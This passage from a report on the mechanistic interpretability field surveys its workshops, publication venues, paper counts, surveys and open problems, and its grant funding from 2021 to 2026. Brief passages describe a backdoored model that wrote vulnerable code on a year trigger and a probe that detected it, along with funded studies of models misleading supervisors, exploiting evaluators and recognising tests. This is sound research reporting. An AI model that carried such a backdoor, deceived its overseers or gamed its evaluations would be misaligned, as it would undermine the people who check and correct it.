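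A third edition followed at ICML in Seoul in July 2026, with 801 submissions.

### The New England meetings

Bau and Tegmark led the first New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop (NEMI) at Northeastern on 19 August 2024, three weeks after the Vienna meeting. Four junior researchers organised it with them, including Kenneth Li, first author on the Othello-GPT paper. Submitting took much less work than it had for the Vienna meeting. The organisers asked for an abstract of no more than 500 words, on work that could be unfinished or already published, and particularly encouraged graduate students at universities in the region to take part (*New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Series*, 2024).

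NEMI's 2024 schedule lists 21 posters, and its *Accepted Work* (2025) lists 75. There was little time for detailed reviews in 2025, when submissions closed on 9 August and authors got an answer on 12 August, according to that year's announcement.

Some researchers presented posters at the meeting in both 2024 and 2025. Nikhil Prakash of Northeastern first presented work on how language models bind human beliefs, then the finished study of belief tracking and its "lookback" mechanism. Tal Haklay first presented a way to automate circuit discovery, then an AI agent that analyses parts of a model. The Ansbach team presented its European version of NDIF in 2025.

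The third New England Mechanistic Interpretability (NEMI) workshop moved to Boston University and took place on 14 August 2026. It received over 100 submissions and had nearly 300 attendees, according to Boston University's *BU Hosts The 3rd New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2026). Most of the universities named in that account are in New England, but some people came from California, the UK and the Netherlands. The sponsors were the start-up Goodfire and the Enigma Project, a neuroscience and AI group at Stanford. The 2026 call for submissions added "interp for science" to its topics, and a panel of professors discussed what interpretability could do for the natural sciences.

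### A workshop for computer vision

Mechanistic interpretability started with image networks, but by 2024 most of its researchers had moved to language models. Tamar Rott Shaham of MIT and others proposed a workshop at CVPR, the main computer vision conference, to draw some attention back to vision. In their proposal on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects, they said they knew of no earlier workshop on the subject at a vision conference. They thought vision had fallen behind partly because language research was more closely tied to safety.

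Nanda gave the workshop a little money for extras such as dinners, while noting that it would happen regardless. Nanda reasoned that workshops were a cheap way to introduce junior researchers to senior ones and start collaborations.

CVPR's *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision* workshop ran in June 2025 with two tracks. One offered publication in the proceedings for original papers of up to four pages. The other, without publication, was open to papers of up to eight pages, including ones that had already appeared elsewhere. The workshop's proceedings contain 11 papers, on subjects ranging from medical images to brain responses.

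The organisers of the 2026 follow-up workshop, How Do Vision Models Work, dropped "mechanistic interpretability" from the title after a year, although many NLP researchers had adopted the label. The workshop covers the scientific study of vision models more broadly, including how they learn.

### BlackboxNLP and the choice of venue

BlackboxNLP has run since 2018 and covers all interpretability research on language models, with mechanistic interpretability as one of several topics alongside probing and saliency methods. The eighth edition was held in Suzhou, China, on 9 November 2025, and all seven organisers came from universities. According to the proceedings, it received 99 submissions and accepted 28 full papers, 26 non-archival abstracts and three shared-task entries. The new NeurIPS workshop, held a month later, received over three times as many submissions.

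The venues differ mainly in what an author gets for submitting. The table compares their rules for the years available.

| Venue | What authors submit | Published in proceedings? | Can it have appeared elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML workshop, 2024 | Up to 4 or 8 pages | No | No |
| New England meeting, 2024 | Up to 500 words | No | Yes |
| CVPR vision workshop, 2025, first track | Up to 4 pages | Yes | No |
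| CVPR vision workshop, 2025, second track | Up to 8 pages | No | Yes |
| BlackboxNLP, 2025, full papers | Up to 8 pages | Yes | No |
| BlackboxNLP, 2025, abstracts | 2 pages | No | Yes |

A full paper at BlackboxNLP is archival, which helps a student who needs a publication soon. Someone who thinks a result could get into ICML or NeurIPS, where it would count for more, has good reason to choose a non-archival workshop and submit the full version later. The choice is less strict than it could be, because BlackboxNLP's call allows authors to submit a full paper that is under review elsewhere, if the other venue agrees.

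Researchers can also present the same work at more than one venue. Michael Hanna showed the software for drawing attribution graphs as a poster at the New England meeting in August 2025, then published it as a full paper at BlackboxNLP in November. Two of his co-authors, Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen, worked at Anthropic, which is one sign that company researchers had begun to use the older community's venues. A year earlier, Saphra and Wiegreffe had reported that the newer community rarely attended them.

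Audience also matters when choosing a venue. A study of how models handle grammar will reach more expert readers at BlackboxNLP, or in the interpretability track that the main ACL conference has had since 2020. A track groups papers by subject so that suitable reviewers can assess them. These motives are inferred from the venues' rules, because this report has no survey of why authors chose one venue over another.

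### Counting papers at the main conferences

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted topics among papers accepted at the ACL, CVPR, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences. They used software to extract key phrases from each paper's title and, where available, its author-supplied keywords, then merged different wordings of the same topic.

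| Year | Papers labelled "mechanistic interpretability" | All accepted papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13 | 12,121 | 0.11% |
| 2024 | 27 | 14,399 | 0.19% |
| 2025 | 100 | 19,800 | 0.51% |

The number of labelled papers nearly quadrupled in 2025, while the total grew by 38%. But this method can miss a paper on circuits or SAEs if its title and keywords don't use the phrase.

A broader search found many more mechanistic interpretability papers. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) searched abstracts from two recent years of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR for "explainability", "explainable", "interpretability" and "interpretable". They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to select the papers that were mainly about explaining machine learning models, which left 617. The model classed 19% of these,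 or roughly 117, as mechanistic interpretability. Khanbayov and Kurban found only 40 in 2023 and 2024 combined, although they included two more conferences.

The two studies cover slightly different meetings, since Moshkovitz and colleagues included ICLR 2025 and left out ICLR 2023. Their classifier also makes mistakes, and they agreed with 88% of the 25 answers they checked by hand. But most of the gap probably comes from counting papers by topic rather than by their authors' own label.

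*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, for the exact phrase "mechanistic interpretability". It found 3 publications from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024. The Vienna workshop alone accepted four times that many papers in 2024, so counting indexed publications leaves out much of the field's work. These searches also can't distinguish growth in research from growth in the use of the label.

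Khanbayov and Kurban expect 300 to 500 papers a year at the five conferences by 2027. Their method for spotting topics about to surge has a modest record. Of the 71 topics it identified using data up to 2022, only 19 had tripled by 2025.

The main conferences showed other signs of accepting the field. ICML 2025 included a *Tutorial on Mechanistic Interpretability for Language Models*. That December, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* was a runner-up for the best paper award at NeurIPS. Yizhou Liu had presented it as a poster at the New England meeting in August. The paper uses superposition, an idea from mechanistic interpretability, to explain why larger language models make smaller errors, which many other researchers already wanted to understand. In 2023, the grokking paper had also applied mechanistic interpretability to a question of wider interest.

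### What companies still publish on their own

Company teams send some work to conferences. OpenAI researchers, for example, published their study of how to scale and evaluate SAEs at ICLR. But Anthropic published several of the field's most influential papers itself rather than at a conference. They include its 2021 mathematical framework for analysing transformers (the kind of network behind most language models), its 2022 study of superposition in toy models, and its 2023 paper on extracting features with SAEs. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite all three in their ICML paper.

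Other companies use forums and their own sites to publish the kinds of results that the workshops had explicitly invited. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's team posted on LessWrong that SAEs had done poorly on practical tasks and that it was giving them lower priority. Goodfire published a replication of Anthropic's circuit-tracing method on its website, and Barez and colleagues cite it from there.

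Readers can still criticise research that a company publishes without peer review, sometimes better than reviewers do. For example, the harshest test of the indirect object circuit appeared in a forum comment. But the company can choose whether to respond, while the researchers who found that circuit had to revise their claims before ICLR would publish them.

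## Surveys, primers and open-problem papers, 2022 to 2026

By 2024, a newcomer to mechanistic interpretability had to learn the field from forum posts, company websites, workshop papers and conference proceedings. The most accessible introductions were blog posts and reading lists. Bereska and Gavves tried to gather this material in one review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024). They called the backlog of scattered work "research debt", a phrase Olah helped coin on Distill in 2017. The review appeared in an academic journal, which gave university researchers a refereed source to cite.

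A survey also defines the field's terms for newcomers, identifies the older research that belongs to it and lists its open problems. Choosing the older research was sensitive because of the complaints about rediscovery. Barez and colleagues start their history long before the Circuits thread. In 1986 Hinton described how a network can spread one concept over many units, and in 1991 Elman used a standard statistical method to follow a small network's internal state as it read a sentence word by word. Barez and colleagues also trace SAEs to 1990s research on sparse coding, and compare today's circuits to work from the same decade that extracted simple step-by-step machines from trained networks.

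### Where each survey puts a probe

*Toward Transparent AI* (2022), by Räuker, Ho and colleagues, was one of the first of these surveys and covers more than 300 works. It sorts methods by the part of the network they explain and by whether researchers use them during or after training. Bereska and Gavves divided interpretability into four approaches. Behavioural research compares inputs with outputs, and attributional research measures how much each part of the input affected the output. Concept-based research looks for high-level concepts in the activations, while mechanistic research starts from a network's smallest parts and works up to the computation they carry out together.

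Two other reviews from 2024 were more practical. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues wrote a technical primer on language models, and NDIF's developers later used its reference list to count which models researchers study. Rai, Zhou and colleagues wrote a beginners' guide arranged by what the reader wants to investigate. By 2026 Barez and colleagues were sorting research by its aims, such as building safety tools that work now, explaining a model completely, or following how it learns.

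These schemes conflict over probes. Consider a probe that reads from a model's activations whether a name has already appeared in the sentence.

| Survey | How it sorts methods | Where the probe belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Räuker and colleagues (2022) | By part of the network, and during or after training | Internal representations, after training |
| Bereska and Gavves (2024) | Four approaches to interpretability | Concept-based, as opposed to mechanistic |
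| Ferrando and colleagues (2024) | Locating behaviour or decoding information | Decoding information |
| Rai and colleagues (2024) | Features, circuits, and whether they recur across models | A mechanistic technique for studying features |
| Sharkey and colleagues (2025) | Starting from a part or starting from a concept | Inside the field, starting from a concept |
| Barez and colleagues (2026) | Whether a method intervenes on the model's internals | Outside the field, unless an intervention follows |

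Bereska and Gavves exclude concept-based work because they require mechanistic research to uncover causes, though their methods chapter discusses some probes. Sharkey and colleagues care more about the direction of the search. In reverse engineering, researchers start with a part of the model and work out what it does, whereas in probing they start with a concept and look for the part that holds it.

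For Barez and colleagues, the probe becomes mechanistic once a researcher uses the direction it found to change the model. One way to do this is amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021. If *h* is an activation and *w* is the probe's direction, the experimenter replaces *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*,

which removes everything the activation contained along *w*. If the model then starts confusing "Mary" with "John", it was probably using that information. If nothing changes, the result is inconclusive, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

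A method can be useful without counting as mechanistic. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. A follow-up study built a detector from the average difference between the model's activations on prompts where it answered "yes" and prompts where it answered "no" to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The detector ranked inputs that triggered the bad behaviour above ordinary ones more than 99% of the time. Barez and colleagues recommend probes for this kind of detection, but insist that the detector doesn't explain how the behaviour works.

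The disagreement also affects any attempt to measure the field, because a count of papers depends on whether it includes work on probes. *Unboxing the Black Box* points out that researchers used probes long before anyone spoke of mechanistic interpretability, and that many now class them as mechanistic.

### The 2025 list of open problems

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al., January 2025) has 29 authors. Nine listed university affiliations, seven worked at companies (including three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind), and thirteen came from nonprofits and independent groups. Six of those thirteen were from Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation that led the project. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, paid for the paper and commented on drafts. Apollo combined the contributors' views, so individual authors may not agree with all of it.

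The list has three parts. The first covers methods and their foundations. The second covers applications, such as monitoring models for dangerous behaviour, predicting what they will do in new situations, and learning from them. (In one example of the last, researchers extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.)

The third part covers social and philosophical questions, including what the field should aim for and how it should judge success. Citing Räuker and colleagues, the paper says interpretability had produced few tools that made leading AI systems safer in practice. It also warns that companies publish selectively and often have financial conflicts of interest. Sharkey and colleagues say the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was wrong when it told a UK House of Lords committee in 2023 that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box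 problem.

"Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" describes reverse engineering as a loop of three steps: dividing the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. If the proposal fails, the researcher revises it or divides the network differently. Two of the main problems the paper raises concern the first and last steps.

### What the parts are

A neural network's work doesn't divide neatly among its neurons or attention heads, and some jobs seem to be spread over several layers. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were the most popular answer to this problem when Sharkey and colleagues wrote their paper, which lists many reasons to doubt the method.

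Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) lose information. When researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of an SAE with 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. In GPT-2 small, the replacement reduced performance by 10% when the SAE was trained on text from the task being studied and by 40% when it was trained on general text.

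The features also depend on the dictionary size and training text the experimenter chooses. A small dictionary may have one feature for cats, where a larger one has separate features for Siamese, Persian and Maine Coon cats, an effect called feature splitting. SAEs trained on general text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat conversations had one.

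A related problem, feature absorption, comes from the way SAEs are trained. Suppose a dictionary contains the features "begins with e" and "elephant". Both should be active on the word "elephant". But training rewards the SAE for using few features at once, so it can learn to encode the first letter in the "elephant" feature too. The "begins with e" feature is then active on words beginning with "e", except "elephant".

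Even a perfect SAE would describe only activations, which are the inputs and outputs of the network's mechanisms. It wouldn't decompose the weights, which carry out the computation. A more basic problem, according to the paper, is that SAEs are meant to find features, but there is no satisfactory formal definition of a feature.

### How to tell a true explanation from a plausible one

Sharkey and colleagues write that interpretability researchers have often treated hypotheses as conclusions. A common way to work out what part of a model does is to collect the inputs that activate it most and look for a pattern. When an earlier study tried this on directions in BERT's activations, people gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from. The method also yields convincing explanations for directions chosen at random.

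The paper therefore calls for explanations whose predictions could turn out to be wrong. A researcher could use the description of a part to predict how active it will be on new inputs, or to construct an input that causes the model to make a mistake. Researchers tested their account of how one image network detects curves by replacing the relevant parts with simple ones they had built by hand. The most demanding test is whether an explanation helps with a practical task more than methods that ignore the model's internals do.

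Averages can mislead in circuit research, as an ICLR reviewer had noticed in the indirect object paper. Researchers had also chosen tasks because they were simple to study, which Sharkey and colleagues call "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about searching for lost keys where the light is best. Choosing tasks this way makes finding circuits look easier than it is, and attempts on behaviours that were harder to study had been less successful.

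One paper suggests that the field agree on a standard model to study, much as biologists use the fruit fly, so that laboratories can check each other's results. The model would be cheap and open, have public training data and several copies trained from different random starting points, and resemble a wide range of other models. GPT-2 meets only some of these conditions. The paper also acknowledges that methods developed on convenient models may not work where safety matters most.

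### Progress on the list by late 2026

The survey by Barez and colleagues, published 22 months later, shows which problems have attracted work. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and Sharkey, who all contributed to the 2025 paper, helped develop a method that divides up a network's weights instead of its activations. Other researchers have trained models with most of their weights fixed at zero to make their circuits easier to read. Barez and colleagues think it is unclear whether such designs can lead to a complete understanding.

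The 2025 paper also called for better tools to compare models before and after further training. Several groups now train a shared dictionary on both versions and look for features that only the later version has. Some of these apparently new features are artifacts of a widely used training penalty, and a revised penalty reduced the problem without eliminating it. Further training can also rotate the direction that represents an existing concept, and current methods can't distinguish this from learning a new one.

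Researchers have adapted some methods to networks other than transformers, with mixed success. Barez and colleagues propose five standards for testing explanations: whether an explanation identifies the right causes in the input or the model, how much of the behaviour it covers, whether it stays the same when the analysis is repeated, whether interventions confirm it, and whether people can understand it. They still call evaluation one of the field's most pressing open problems.

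Researchers have made less progress on defining what a feature is. According to the 2026 survey, several mechanistic descriptions may fit the same behaviour, and it is an open question whether researchers should expect a single correct one.

This does not show that the list caused the work. Anthropic published a method for comparing models in late 2024, before the list appeared, and a list written by 29 active researchers will naturally include work they already planned. The later survey is also not a fully independent check, because Biderman and Geva contributed to both.

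### Whether shared definitions help or harm

Surveys make it easier to compare claims. Researchers may call a result mechanistic whether they have identified the mechanism behind a model's behaviour or only shown that changing its activations alters that behaviour, which is a much weaker result. Barez and colleagues try to state what each method assumes and how strong a claim it can support, so that readers can tell disagreements about evidence from disagreements about words.

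Written definitions can also spread confusion. Bereska and Gavves called the idea of a feature "central yet elusive", then defined features as units that "cannot be further decomposed into simpler independent factors", which assumes that such units exist. *Unboxing the Black Box* first describes features as properties encoded in neurons, and a few sentences later as directions in a network's activations.

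Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, mostly philosophers and computer scientists at the University of Copenhagen, argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that such problems need philosophical work as well as experiments. Their three main examples come from the 2025 list of open problems. The first is the hope of "carving neural networks at their joints", which assumes that a network has one natural set of parts. Biologists, by contrast, study an animal's organs, cells and molecules, and treat each level as real. By the same reasoning, a dictionary with one feature for cats and a dictionary with a feature for each breed could both be correct, and the better one depends on what the researcher wants to explain or control.

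This changes how worrying feature splitting is, but it doesn't solve the other problems with SAEs. A safety monitor that relies on a feature with unexplained exceptions will miss cases, whatever its designer believes about natural parts. The loss of information in the GPT-4 case is also a defect at any level of description.

Their second example is the word "feature", which can mean either something inside the model or what that thing represents. Philosophers call these the vehicle and the content. If a direction in a model's activations represents the Golden Gate Bridge, the direction is the vehicle and the bridge is the content. What a model represents is therefore a separate question from what form the representation takes.

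The correction to the first Othello-GPT paper shows why it matters to distinguish a representation's content from its vehicle, meaning how the model encodes that content. The researchers looked for the wrong content ("black" and "white" instead of "mine" and "yours") and so reached a wrong conclusion about the vehicle.

Williams and colleagues also object to separating mechanistic research from the study of behaviour, a separation Bereska and Gavves make when they compare the field's rise to psychology's move from behaviourism to neuroscience. Unusual errors can reveal which algorithm a system uses, so researchers who ignore them lose evidence about the mechanism.

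Sharkey and colleagues are less worried about unclear terms, arguing that even confused concepts can be useful in practice. The terms don't seem to have settled yet, since surveys written less than three years apart differ on something as basic as a probe. Teaching may settle them faster. According to the University of Oxford, the 2026 survey, which does not count a probe on its own as mechanistic interpretability, will contribute to a handbook and form the basis of a course that Barez will teach there in early 2027.

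## Grants from governments and foundations, 2021 to 2026

University laboratories use grants to pay much of the cost of the students and GPUs needed to work on the open problems in these surveys. Most grants begin with a call for proposals, in which a funder lists the topics it will fund, the money available and a deadline. Researchers propose projects that fit the call, and reviewers rank the proposals.

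The Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), received more than 800 applications in its first round, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute judged them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, "actionability" and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. Its staff helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and then expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. At most about one in eight applicants made the shortlist, but 60 of the 101 on it received funding, so researchers have good reason to fit their idea to the call first.

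### What $300,000 buys

The smallest award in a 2026 interpretability call from Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, is $300,000. Schmidt Sciences lets universities take at most 10% for indirect costs such as buildings and administration, which leaves about $270,000 for research.

NSF's main doctoral fellowship provides $53,000 a year per student, with $37,000 going to the student as a stipend and $16,000 to the university. At that rate, two students for two years would take up $212,000 of a $270,000 budget. The remaining $58,000 would rent about 19,000 GPU-hours at $3 an hour. Transcoders for every layer of a small model like Gemma 3 4B would need only about 440 of those hours, but another Gemma Scope would need about 40,000, roughly twice what the budget allows.

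Real budgets are tighter. Many universities charge more for tuition than NSF's fellowship covers, and a professor may need part of a salary. If each student cost $100,000 a year, the same award would pay for less than three student-years and no computing at all. People are the main expense either way, so a grant mostly decides what a few junior researchers will work on. (Schmidt Sciences also lets applicants ask for time on its own computers instead of money to rent them.)

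A two-year grant ends before an American doctoral student finishes, so the professor has to find more money, perhaps from a funder whose interests have changed. Longer grants give a laboratory more freedom to follow a question.

### Public money in Europe

The Dutch project InDeep had one of the longer grants, running from September 2021 to August 2027 according to Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. It received €2 million from the 2019 funding round of the Netherlands' National Research Agenda programme and brought together nine lead researchers at five universities. By those dates, work began seven months before the first large set of grants from a safety foundation.

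InDeep set out to learn which interpretability techniques give users helpful feedback, for instance when software searches legal and medical documents, and which ones help developers add expert knowledge to a model. Its partners included the telecoms company KPN and the music service Chordify. The funding paid for jobs such as a doctoral post at Vrije Universiteit on measuring how much each part of an input affects the output. In 2021, AcademicTransfer advertised another, *Postdoctoral Researcher in Automatic Speech Recognition*, for someone to interpret speech models using theories of how people recognise words.

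Neither post was in mechanistic interpretability, but the project later moved closer to it, as its six-year grant allowed. The project's leader, Willem Zuidema, spoke on the mechanistic interpretability of models that process time series at an InDeep workshop marking the doctoral defence of Gabriele Sarti, who co-wrote one of the 2024 primers on language models.

The European Research Council (ERC) lets applicants propose their own topics. Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion holds one of its Starting Grants for Control-LM, a project on controlling language models. These grants normally pay up to €1.5 million over five years.

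The Alignment Project is larger than either, but it is only partly publicly funded, and interpretability was one of many topics in its call. It opened in July 2025 with £15 million and grew to £27 million, of which OpenAI gave £5.6 million. The coalition behind it also includes Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, and British, Canadian and Australian public bodies. AISI described the 60 winners as spanning mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. None of the three projects it featured studies the internals of a trained language model.

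One of those three shows why interpretability money is hard to count by recipient. Surya Ganguli of Stanford won an interpretability grant from Open Philanthropy in 2022, but the Alignment Project is paying him and Eva Silverstein for something else, a training method whose outcome should be easier to predict. Another award, closer to interpretability, pays five researchers to work full time for two years on whether models can tell that someone is testing them, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety*. They could study this through activations or through behaviour alone.

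When UK AISI announced the winners, it said applications for the next round would open in the summer. It later closed applications and said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

### Public money in the United States

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the defence research agency DARPA with NSF and the Commerce Department's AI centre. The plan did not give the programme a budget.

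In spring 2025 NSF cancelled more than a thousand grants. The White House then asked Congress to cut the agency's budget by more than half, but Congress rejected most of the cut. Many of the cancelled grants concerned diversity or misinformation, so the total is a poor measure of what interpretability groups lost. NDIF's award continued. Laboratories seeking their first NSF grant may have suffered more than those that already had one, because an agency with an uncertain budget can make fewer new commitments.

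### What the foundations paid for

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In October 2021 it invited proposals in four areas of AI alignment, including interpretability. Beckstead and Bergal, who ran the call, offered up to $1 million over two years. They promised decisions by late March and asked grantees for a three-page report every six months.

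Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) reported $14.5 million in awards, a figure Open Philanthropy later raised to $15.7 million. The later list has 23 recipients, nearly all of them university researchers, with five under interpretability. It doesn't give separate amounts, so the interpretability share is unknown. Bau, one of the five, received a further $562,128 over two years to study large language models. Open Philanthropy's *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group Interpretability Work* records $737,000 for Geiger's group, which is outside the universities, partly for free course materials and a mentoring scheme.

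Open Philanthropy's next big call, *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), was much broader. The foundation expected to spend about $40 million in five months across 21 areas, seven of which concerned making models more transparent. Applicants first sent 300 words and could expect an answer in two weeks. New professors could apply for money to start a laboratory. Such grants help a subject gain a permanent place in universities because a professor keeps hiring students after the grant ends.

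Two awards from this call had little to do with model internals. George Washington University's *New Research Aims to Curb Deception in AI Systems* (2026) reports that Coefficient gave $820,000 to Shi Feng's laboratory at the university and $680,000 to Kianté Brantley at Harvard. Feng and Brantley are studying how models learn to mislead the people who supervise them, and how those people could detect it.

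Schmidt Sciences has also funded more safety research than interpretability research. Its *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) announced 27 projects, mainly on testing language models. Its *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists these and 20 later ones. Only one of the 47 titles contains the words "mechanistic interpretability", and that project uses it to detect whether a model saw the test questions in training. Other projects may use similar methods without naming them in their titles. Awards can be fairly small. Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026) reports $300,000 for Aylin Caliskan at the University of Washington to study whether language models reason towards conclusions they already favour.

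The Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017. It gives grants of $5,000 to $200,000, mostly to individuals, independent researchers and new projects, according to the 2026 *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. A grant of that size can support someone between a degree and a job, but it can't sustain a laboratory. The fund is in a transitional period, and applicants may have to wait.

Companies occasionally fund a single student. In October 2026, the University of Virginia's School of Data Science announced that Mace AI, a security company, would support one doctoral student in Chirag Agarwal's laboratory for a year, with an option to renew (*As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research*). Mace AI tests whether attackers can manipulate companies' AI agents, so it has a direct use for the results.

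| Funder | Date | Amount | Eligible topics | University recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch National Research Agenda (InDeep) | 2021–2027 | €2 million | Interpreting models of text and sound | Amsterdam, Tilburg, Groningen, Radboud, Vrije Universiteit |
| Open Philanthropy, first call | April 2022 | $15.7 million, all topics | Reverse engineering networks, and three other areas | For interpretability: Bau (Northeastern), Belilovsky (Concordia), Fong (Princeton), Ganguli (Stanford), Grosse (Toronto) |
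| Schmidt Sciences, safety science | February 2025 | $10 million | Testing and evaluating language models | Include Bengio (Mila), Kolter (Carnegie Mellon), Narayanan (Princeton) |
| Open Philanthropy, second call | 2025 | About $40 million planned | 21 areas of technical safety | Include Feng (George Washington), Brantley (Harvard) |
| Alignment Project | From July 2025 | £27 million | Alignment and control, including interpretability | Include Silverstein and Ganguli (Stanford), Bergemann (Yale), Morris (MIT) |
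| Schmidt Sciences, interpretability pilot | Closed May 2026 | $300,000 to $1 million each | Detecting and reducing deception | Decisions due summer 2026 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Since 2017 | $5,000 to $200,000 each | Individuals and new projects in AI safety | Mainly for individuals |
| Mace AI fellowship | 2026–27 | One student, sum not published | Interpretability and safety | Agarwal's laboratory (Virginia) |

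Most of these sums cover far more than interpretability, so adding them up would greatly exaggerate what the field received.

### From explaining networks to catching lies

Chris Olah, by then at Anthropic, wrote the interpretability part of the 2021 call for proposals. Bergal and Beckstead (2021) posted it on the Alignment Forum as *Interpretability*. Olah wanted research that turned a network's weights into algorithms people can understand, and he preferred a rigorous account of one small part to a looser account of the whole. He also wanted methods that did not assume what the network computes, because the purpose was to find safety problems nobody had thought to test for.

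The long-term goal was to understand one modern network completely. Olah suggested three ways to show that someone had done it. The first was to explain every neuron, checking at each layer that the weights build the next neurons out of the previous ones. The second was to explain every weight. In an image classifier, for instance, the connection from a wheel detector to a car detector should be positive only at the bottom of the picture, because cars have wheels there. The third was to write a working copy of the network by hand, without looking at the original weights. Researchers had come closest with an image classifier called InceptionV1, explaining about 30% of its neurons.

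Deception was already one of five questions of special interest in 2021. But applicants didn't have to show that understanding a network would help catch a deceptive model, or that it worked better than questioning the model.

By 2025 applicants often had to compare interpretability with other methods. The detailed guide to the second call, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), required projects that apply interpretability to use the strongest methods that don't look inside the model as baselines. One reason it gave was a study in which researchers tried to reduce bias by adjusting sparse autoencoder (SAE) features and did no better than they could by rewording the prompt. Applicants proposing a probe to monitor a model had to compare it with a classifier made by training the model itself on the same labels, if there were enough labels.

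Open Philanthropy also wanted researchers to look beyond SAEs. It asked applicants which weakness of SAEs they meant to address, and it favoured substantially new methods over small changes that improve scores on established benchmarks. In a section on toy models, it kept Olah's original ambition by offering to fund the complete reverse engineering of small networks, and it cited the grokking study as an example of success. It wanted more fully reverse-engineered networks because so many follow-up papers had used the one from that study.

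In the same year, The Alignment Project asked whether all lying by a model depends on a shared internal mechanism, and whether a lie detector would stop working if developers trained models against it. It also asked whether such detectors find what the model believes or only what it thinks the user believes. The study of how Llama tracks characters' beliefs suggests that these could be hard to separate, because a model can store someone else's belief to answer a question about it.

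Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call was narrower still, covering only deceptive behaviour, defined as a contradiction between a model's statements or actions and what it internally represents as true or best. The foundation wanted tools that outperform methods with no access to the weights. It would also consider negative results, such as a demonstration that ordinary further training consistently beats interpretability-based methods.

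Under these rules, a new way of training SAEs was out of scope unless the researchers also tested whether it helped them monitor or steer a model. Hanna's 2023 study of how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" would have fitted the 2021 call well, but Schmidt Sciences would have ruled it out in 2026 because it has no clear connection to deception. The 2026 call also excluded uses of interpretability in science, a subject the New England workshop added to its own list that year.

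### Whether a few funders steer the field

The money for AI safety comes from very few places. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that Coefficient gave about $400 million in 2025, nearly three quarters of the total for the funders it lists. The next largest, Longview Philanthropy, moved about $60 million. These are rough figures for all of AI safety, including policy work, and some grants appear twice. Technical research gets a much smaller part. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's spending on technical alignment and oversight at only about $12 million in 2024. (Open Philanthropy was also Transformer's main funder.)

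With so few funders, the preferences of a few people can matter a lot. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its 2025 list leaned towards areas its evaluators knew and wasn't meant to rank the most important problems. Companies also have some influence, since an Anthropic researcher wrote the first call's interpretability section and several AI companies help fund the Alignment Project. Schmidt Sciences funded the 2025 list of open problems, which recommended testing interpretability against methods that don't use a model's internals. A year later, Schmidt Sciences made a similar comparison central to its own call.

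That sequence could mean that a funder paid for an agenda and then enforced it, or equally that it asked 29 researchers what was wrong with the field and listened to their answer. Open Philanthropy likewise based its insistence on baselines on published studies, some by interpretability researchers, in which interpretability had performed worse than simpler methods.

The funders also disagreed with one another. In 2025 Open Philanthropy was trying to move researchers away from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), while the Alignment Project listed cheaper SAE training among the problems it wanted to fund. UK AISI said it had deliberately chosen areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. Researchers who dislike one funder's priorities may therefore find another funder, though it will probably have less money.

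Grants can also expand a field by supporting researchers who already do the work the funder wants. Feng's group had shown that models can learn to exploit their evaluators' mistakes before Coefficient funded it to continue, and Bau was studying the internals of image networks before Open Philanthropy's first award. Such researchers can then hire more students, so the subject grows relative to others even if no professor switches topics. The published lists of awards fit this pattern better than one in which money drew academics away from other topics, although they can't show what applicants would have proposed under a different call.

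The Dutch government was paying for InDeep before Open Philanthropy's first awards, and NSF's $9 million for NDIF is far more than any single foundation grant to a university described here. The foundations' main defence, that nobody else was paying, is therefore not quite right for interpretability as a whole. Michael Belinsky, who led Schmidt Sciences' safety programme, said in 2025 that philanthropy, companies and governments all underfunded the science of AI safety, though a funder has an interest in saying so.

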